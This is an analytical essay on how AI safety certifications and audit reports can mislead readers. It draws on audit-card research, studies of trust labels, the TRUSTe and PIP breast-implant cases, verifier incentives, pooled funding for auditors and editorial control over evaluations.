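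The general US ban on deceptive practices also applies to claims about AI safety. The Federal Trade Commission's Green Guides, which apply that ban to environmental claims, advise sellers who display a certifier's seal to make clear which benefits it refers to. They add that sellers still need evidence for every claim that consumers reasonably take from the seal. The guides do not cover AI safety, but their reasoning fits it well and suggests that a badge reading "ISO 42001 Certified" beside a chatbot's name should at least have the words "AI management system" next to it.

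The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans displaying a quality mark without authorisation. It also bans claiming that a body has approved a product when it has not, or when the trader does not comply with the terms of the approval. The directive protects consumers, so a company that buys an AI service would have to rely on its contract or on other laws. In Illinois, section 10(f) could apply if a frontier developer used a certificate to make a misleading claim about catastrophic risk.

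### What Audit Cards add to test reports

These rules on marks do not cover reports of model tests, where the usual problem is missing information. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Reuel and colleagues propose a standard set of details to report with every evaluation, either on a separate card or within an existing report. They drew the list from 25 earlier papers and refined it in interviews with ten people who design, run or study evaluations.

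An audit card covers six subjects:

- **Who:** the auditors' expertise and background.
- **What:** the system tested, the purpose of the test, and the changes that would make the result obsolete.
- **How:** the procedure and how to interpret the scores.
- **Access and resources:** the auditors' access to the model, and their time, computing power and funding.
- **Integrity:** who chose the auditors, who paid them, and any conflicts of interest.
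- **Review:** whether anyone independent checked the work, and how readers can report errors.

For all six, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside testers. They gave each report 0, 1 or 2 for each of the six subjects and for justifications, assumptions and limitations. The average score was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what was tested (1.25), and lowest for access and resources (0.35) and integrity (0.15).

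Only seven of the 20 gave any details of the auditors' access or resources. Three addressed how the auditors were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, but mostly described the terms for people hired to provide a human comparison, not for the auditors. Four mentioned a review before publication. None stated what would make its results obsolete, though substantial retraining or a new use for the model might do so.

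OpenAI's system card for o1, the document it published about the model's abilities and risks, scored 1 on justifications, limitations and what was tested. A report on the same model by AISI, an outside tester, scored 2 on all three. AISI's report was the better source on why the testers chose their tasks and what their results could not show. The two documents had the same scores on everything else, including 0 for integrity, and neither explained how the testers were selected or paid. The scores do not show whether OpenAI summarised the outside testing accurately.

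Staufer and colleagues scored how fully each report described its evaluation, not how good the evaluation was, so a report that stated and justified having no outside review could get full marks for review. A three-point scale is crude, and auditors could fill in a card falsely. Filling in a card completely also takes time, which small organisations may struggle to find when they get only a few days with a model. Still, most of the missing details are facts the auditors already know, such as how long they had and who paid them.

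Existing rules rarely call for these details. Of the 21 laws, policies and other frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight required or recommended disclosure about integrity, and two did so for access and resources.

### Rewriting a vague claim

The invented developer might advertise that "version 4.1 is certified, independently tested and aligned with best practice". With the details from an audit card, and some further invented facts, it could write this instead:

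"On 3 March, an outside auditor tested version 4.1, with its usual safeguards on, by submitting 1,000 English requests for help with serious crimes, once each. Our staff wrote the requests. The model refused 962 of them under the rule in Appendix B. We chose and paid the auditor, which was free to publish its report without our approval. No outside standard sets a pass mark for this test. The result does not apply if we retrain the model or change its filters. Our AI management system is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, but that certificate does not cover the model's behavior."

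The certificate is now described in separate sentences because a different body checked a different subject. "Aligned with best practice" has been removed because no document supported it. For a two-sentence banner, the developer could write: "Version 4.1 refused 962 of 1,000 harmful requests written by our staff, in a test run by an outside auditor on 3 March. There is no agreed pass mark."

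## Whether readers are misled

A developer can describe its certificate accurately and still leave customers with the wrong idea, because customers have their own assumptions about what auditors do. For decades, accounting researchers have studied how often this happens, and psychologists have begun to study it for AI.

### Three failures

An attestation can fail its readers in three ways, each of which takes different evidence to prove.

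The statement may be false. Suppose the auditor of version 4.1 reports 962 refusals out of 1,000 prompts but submitted only 400 prompts and guessed the results for the rest. The developer's server logs would show only 400 requests, so an investigator could use them to prove the statement false without asking what any reader believed.

An announcement of a certification may be true but cover less than readers assume. A hospital's purchasing manager, for example, might take "Our AI management system is certified" to mean that someone checked the model's medical answers. The wording alone can't show whether readers make this mistake, so a researcher would have to show purchasing managers the announcement, ask them what the certifier examined, and compare their answers with the certificate's scope. The researcher could also tell a second group the scope and see whether their purchases differed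 from the first group's.

The statement may also be true and correctly understood, but rest on criteria too weak to matter. A buyer who knows that version 4.2 passed because the developer lowered its threshold to 80% understands the result, but the threshold may not protect anyone. To find out, a researcher would need to compare how much harm is caused by models that pass and models that fail.

No published experiment appears to have tested how people read attestations about frontier AI developers. The nearest evidence comes from studies of company audits, assurance on sustainability reports, and labels on AI products, most of which are hypothetical.

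### What readers expect of an auditor

Accounting researchers use the term "audit expectation gap" for the difference between what people expect of auditors and what they think auditors deliver. Part of the gap comes from expectations that no auditor could meet. Quick, who reviewed the research, divides the rest into deficient standards, where the rules require less than people can reasonably expect, and deficient performance, where people think auditors fall short of the existing rules. The most common disagreements are about detecting fraud. Readers of an AI audit might similarly assume that the auditor would catch a developer hiding a bad result, but an auditor at AAL-1, the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels, could not.

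Explaining the auditor's job in the report has not worked well as a remedy. *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* tested this with German auditors and users of financial statements, who read a summary of a company's accounts and an auditor's report. Some reports included the explanations that the international standard required, and others gave only the opinion. It found strong evidence that the gap between the two groups over the auditor's responsibilities persisted. Coram and Wang (2020), in *The effect of disclosing key audit matters and accounting standard precision*, tested whether describing the most important matters in the audit would help nonprofessional readers. By itself, this did not change the gap either.

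These results suggest that writing longer AI audit reports may not prevent misunderstandings. But the added text in both experiments described the audit in general or its most difficult parts. A sentence that rules out one specific misreading, such as "this certificate does not cover the model's behavior", might work better.

Readers also have trouble with levels of assurance. *Managing Expectations* (2025) compares MBA students, who stood in for nonprofessional investors, with experienced auditors. The students had less confidence in sustainability information with limited assurance than with reasonable assurance, but the difference was too small compared with the auditors'.

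The format of the report may also matter. In *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments*, nonprofessional investors saw a company's financial and sustainability results together with assurance reports. The level of assurance on the sustainability information affected their investment judgments only when its report was separate from the one on the financial information. With separate reports, they judged the investment more favourably when the sustainability assurance was limited, although limited assurance rests on less evidence. They may not have confused the two levels, since an investment judgment depends on more than trust in a report. Still, the findings suggest that a developer should report limited assurance on a safety claim separately from a fuller examination of something else.

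### Labels on AI products

Most studies of AI labels measure whether they raise trust, which is easier than measuring whether that trust is justified. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed a sample of 302 Swiss adults representative by age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, read about a certification label, and then rated the same systems again, assuming the systems had earned the label.

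Average trust rose after participants saw a label, from 49.4 to 58.5 for high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes ones. The study had no comparison group that gave two ratings without seeing a label, so part of the rise may come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the Swiss Digital Initiative's Digital Trust Label, which has 35 criteria under four headings. They asked whether the criteria under each heading matched what the interviewees expected. Eleven said the security criteria did, but only two said so of "fair user interaction". Twelve people are too few for a reliable percentage, but this is fairly direct evidence that readers can misunderstand what a label covers. Several interviewees also wanted a measure of how often the AI was right, which the label lacked, and some worried that a label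 without one could encourage "blind trust".

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) added comparison groups. Participants imagined applying for a job through an invented AI system that decides whom to interview. In the first experiment, with 128 people, a label for "trustworthy AI" raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, a simple label raised it by 2.1 points, and a label that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised it by 2.6. The longer label gave no test results, so the names of the principles were enough to increase trust.

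Both experiments recruited volunteers through social media and direct messages. The third experiment was stronger, with 846 people from a British sample meant to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. In it, the longer label raised trust in competence by about 0.8 points, with no significant difference between high and low stakes. The comparison group read that its system had not received a label, which may have lowered that group's trust. De Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less. If that happens with real products, a developer with a safe but uncertified model could lose customers to a competitor whose model was certified against weak criteria.

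*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), an online study, found that seals generally did not change trust in an AI system, though they raised it among people who trusted the organisation that issued them. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood these seals least. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites similarly mixed results for labels in online shopping.

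An experiment in *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) comes close to testing the difference between certifying a company's procedures and certifying its product. It compared users' reactions to certification of the AI application, the development process and the management system. People found a certificate for the application the most trustworthy for high-risk uses, while certification of the management system seemed the most effective for low-risk ones.

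Readers therefore seem able to take account of what was certified, at least when they are told what it was. If an announcement shortens "the management system for these models" to "these models", readers lose that information.

A grade can give readers more information than a badge. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. Trust rose with the grade, and people rated products without a label about the same as those with the intermediate grade.

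All these products were hypothetical, so nobody could say whether participants trusted them too much. It is also reasonable to trust a system somewhat more after learning that independent experts have approved it.

There is less research on what happens when people use a certified system. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a consultancy's summary of an academic study, describes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they used it, certification raised average trust from 3.19 to 3.53 and lowered vigilance from 3.87 to 3.67. Afterwards these effects faded, and people judged the system mainly by how reliable it had been. Certification also helped them follow correct advice from an unreliable system more often, so it did not simply make them credulous.

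Users can discover from experience that a certificate is misleading if the system often makes visible mistakes. Experience helps much less with catastrophic risk. A laboratory that uses a model every day will learn how well it identifies bacteria, but not whether it would help a stranger make a weapon.

### Do expert buyers read the scope?

A defender of current practice could reply that ordinary consumers are the wrong people to study. Banks, hospitals and government departments buy most enterprise AI products through staff who can ask for the full report, read its scope, and reject a supplier whose certificate covers the wrong thing. If these buyers understand a certificate, it does not matter much that other people find it confusing.

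Some evidence supports this. The auditors in *Managing Expectations* took more account of limited assurance than the students did. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, another summary of academic work, reports on interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users, in which the lay users viewed certification more positively than the experts did. The CFA Institute (2024), a professional body for investment analysts, tells investors to check which figures an assurance report covers and to judge whether the criteria are reasonable. One of its examples is Coca-Cola's 2022 sustainability report, for which some of the criteria came from the company's own manuals. An investor who followed this advice would learn this from the appendices.

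But readers may not follow advice to read the appendix. When Gray, Turner, Coram and Mock (2011) held focus groups on audit reports, users, including bankers, analysts and nonprofessional investors, often misinterpreted "reasonable assurance", "materiality" and "sampling". Professional experience in a neighbouring field may therefore not be enough to understand such terms.

Even a reader who fully understood a report could not tell from it whether a refusal rate of 95% is high enough. Expert buyers' choices also affect people who never saw the certificate, such as job applicants whom a certified system rejects and people whom a misused model might harm.

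### The TRUSTe seal

When a seal rests on weak criteria, the sites that carry it can be less trustworthy than those that don't. This happened with TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites from the late 1990s. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* (2006), Benjamin Edelman compared the sites that had a seal with the rest of a list of more than 500,000 popular sites, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that warned users about problems such as spam and harmful downloads. By these ratings, 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others.

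About 54 of every 1,000 certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 25 of every 1,000 uncertified sites. Most certified sites were fine, but the seal was slight evidence against trusting a site. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. Sites that had trouble winning trust had more reason to buy a seal, and TRUSTe did little to screen them out. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites.

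TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, its practices or the site itself first. Edelman's figures could still be right, because TRUSTe judged how sites handled personal information while SiteAdvisor looked at other kinds of harm. A site might have a better privacy policy because of TRUSTe and still send spam. Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo?* reports a more basic complaint, that the seal showed a site had a privacy policy but not necessarily a good one. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

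TRUSTe's case therefore involves two of the failures. Shoppers who took the seal as a sign of general honesty read it too broadly, and those who read it correctly may still have relied on weak privacy criteria.

In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had falsely told the public it rechecked certified companies every year, when it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case. The FTC could compare TRUSTe's promise with what it had done, without having to define what makes a website trustworthy. Regulators are likely to be in a similar position with AI, because a missed audit is much easier to prove than an inadequate threshold.

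### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after PIP had sold implants to women around the world. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system under EU law, which allowed the company to put the CE mark on its implants.

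Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times and announced every visit in advance. It did not examine the company's business records or have the implants tested. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued the certifier. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company was not using the approved silicone.

The EU Court of Justice ruled on the case, C-219/15, in February 2017. It held that a certifier in TÜV Rheinland's position had no general duty to make surprise inspections, examine devices or read business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The Court left the question of when a certifier that failed in its duties would owe patients compensation to national law.

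The manufacturer, PIP, lied to its certifier, but patients could also misunderstand what the certificate covered. Someone who sees a safety mark on a medical implant may well assume that an outsider has looked at the implants. The EU's later medical device regulation, adopted in 2017, brings the certifier's work closer to that assumption by requiring surprise audits at least once every five years.

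An AI developer could deceive a certifier in a similar way, by showing it one version of a model and selling another. Surprise inspections could help catch this only if the inspectors compared the two versions, and an audit of the management system alone might not require that.

### Certification that improves practice

A certificate may be worth having even if some readers misunderstand it, because a company may have to improve to get it. TRUSTe claimed that every site it certified had to make changes, which is some evidence of this, but TRUSTe had an interest in saying so and did not show that the changes mattered.

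Better evidence comes from ISO 14001, an environmental standard that, like ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for a management system but no limits on the results. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American industrial facilities and found that certified facilities reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones, even after allowing for past emissions and past legal compliance. Certification was not assigned at random, so better management might still explain some of the difference.

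This is a good reason to think a management standard can work without a pass mark. Whether it applies to AI is uncertain. American facilities already had to report their emissions, so researchers could compare certified and uncertified ones, but nobody keeps a comparable count of the harm done by each developer's models.

### Freedman and Scholl on competing verifiers

The PIP and TRUSTe certifiers needed to keep their customers, and AI auditors will too. Andrew Freedman, who leads the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, thinks a market in licensed verifiers can work if the government sets its terms. Under his proposal, the government would define the required safety outcomes and license private organisations to check whether developers meet them. Participation would be voluntary, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to ensure the required outcomes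 could lose its licence.

Freedman argues that this would separate technical questions from political ones. Legislators would decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists would work out how to measure it. Verifiers would also compete to develop better tests, which a government department might be slow to do.

The economist Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks Freedman's verifiers would compete on speed and cost instead. His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans and paid agencies to rate the packages. If an agency would not give a package the top rating, AAA, the bank could take it to a competitor. An agency that refused lost business at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were too small to threaten an agency's survival. The agencies had government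 recognition, as Freedman's verifiers would.

Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier earns $600,000 a year from a developer that will leave if the audit is strict, and that the verifier's licence is worth $10 million. Leniency is profitable unless it raises the chance of losing the licence that year by more than 6 percentage points. A regulator might catch lenient verifiers often enough to deter leniency about ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong prices. Deterrence would be much harder for catastrophes, because if lenient audits led to one every 50 years, the regulator could wait decades for an outcome that justified taking away a licence.

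Most of the harm from an AI disaster would also fall on people other than the developers and their customers. Scholl therefore expects some customers to prefer lenient verifiers, whereas a building's buyer wants strict fire inspections because a fire could hurt them.

His argument is strongest where standards are vague. If the government required every model to refuse 99% of a fixed list of prompts, a verifier that passed a model at 96% would be easy to catch, and one that did only the required minimum would still be doing something useful. If the standard required only that risk be "acceptable", a lenient verdict would be hard to tell from a difference of opinion. Freedman's proposal therefore depends on the government writing measurable standards for outcomes, which nobody yet knows how to do well for catastrophic risk.

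Some evidence also counts against Scholl's prediction. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, lost its customers after Enron's fraud came to light, so a scandal can destroy an audit firm. Scholl replies that governments have since avoided letting another large accounting firm fail, because so few are left. He notes that an accounting firm that audited FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, was fined only $745,000.

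No one has shown that an AI evaluator changed a conclusion to keep a client, and METR's published criticisms of Anthropic's reasoning suggest that at least one has resisted the pressure to do so. But evaluators do feel that pressure. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, says some have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

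### Pooled funding

One proposed remedy is to stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading company contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. A company spending $19 billion to $100 billion would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide who qualified as an assessor, and select and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate between companies to avoid becoming dependent on one.

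A $10 million contribution would pay for 16 AAL-1 audits, even at the top of Brundage and colleagues' cost range. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment.

An experiment on factories in Gujarat, India, suggests that such arrangements can work. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that auditors chosen and paid by the factories regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

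The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show that pooled payment alone would be enough. The repeat measurements also worked because pollution has a unit and a legal limit. Someone could similarly rerun the 1,000 prompts and catch an auditor who reported 962 refusals when the model gave 812, but nobody could check the statement "we agree that the risk is low" that way.

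Scholl instead objects that random assignment would stop verifiers from winning clients by developing better tests. A fund could partly address this by giving more work to auditors whose results held up when others repeated the tests. But the fund would then have to judge quality itself, which would require staff with much the same skills as the auditors.

Pooled funding also leaves developers in control of access. METR took no fee for its Hugging Face investigation, but concern about future invitations still influenced its drafting. Even if a fund paid METR's salaries, it could not make OpenAI grant access. Requiring access would take a contract with every contributor to the fund or a law like the Illinois Act.

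### Editorial control and publication

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also asked developers to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as internal safety staff. Under these terms, Anthropic could not have held a veto over METR's review of its sabotage report, but a developer could still decline to invite back an evaluator it disliked. Having several groups would reduce that risk, because the others would still be evaluating a developer that dropped one critic.

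Editorial control is most useful against false or selective statements. An auditor who has it can report that a developer removed 40 awkward prompts, but it does not help the auditor decide how many refusals are enough.

Publishing evaluation results helps with more of the problem. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. Another evaluator might notice that all the prompts were in English, or that two auditors had passed similar models at very different thresholds. Over time, researchers could also compare published results with reported incidents, which is the only way to find out whether the criteria are related to actual harm.

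Some details have to stay secret, and a legal duty to publish can encourage companies to do only the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that this tends to happen when organisations commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. New York City's experience with bias audits of hiring software suggests that someone also has to check whether companies publish the reports.

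Customers may not read a published report. The nonprofessional investors in the 2011 focus groups said they got financial data from secondary sources and did not look for the auditor's report. To reach readers like them, the scope and the result have to be in the announcement, next to the badge.
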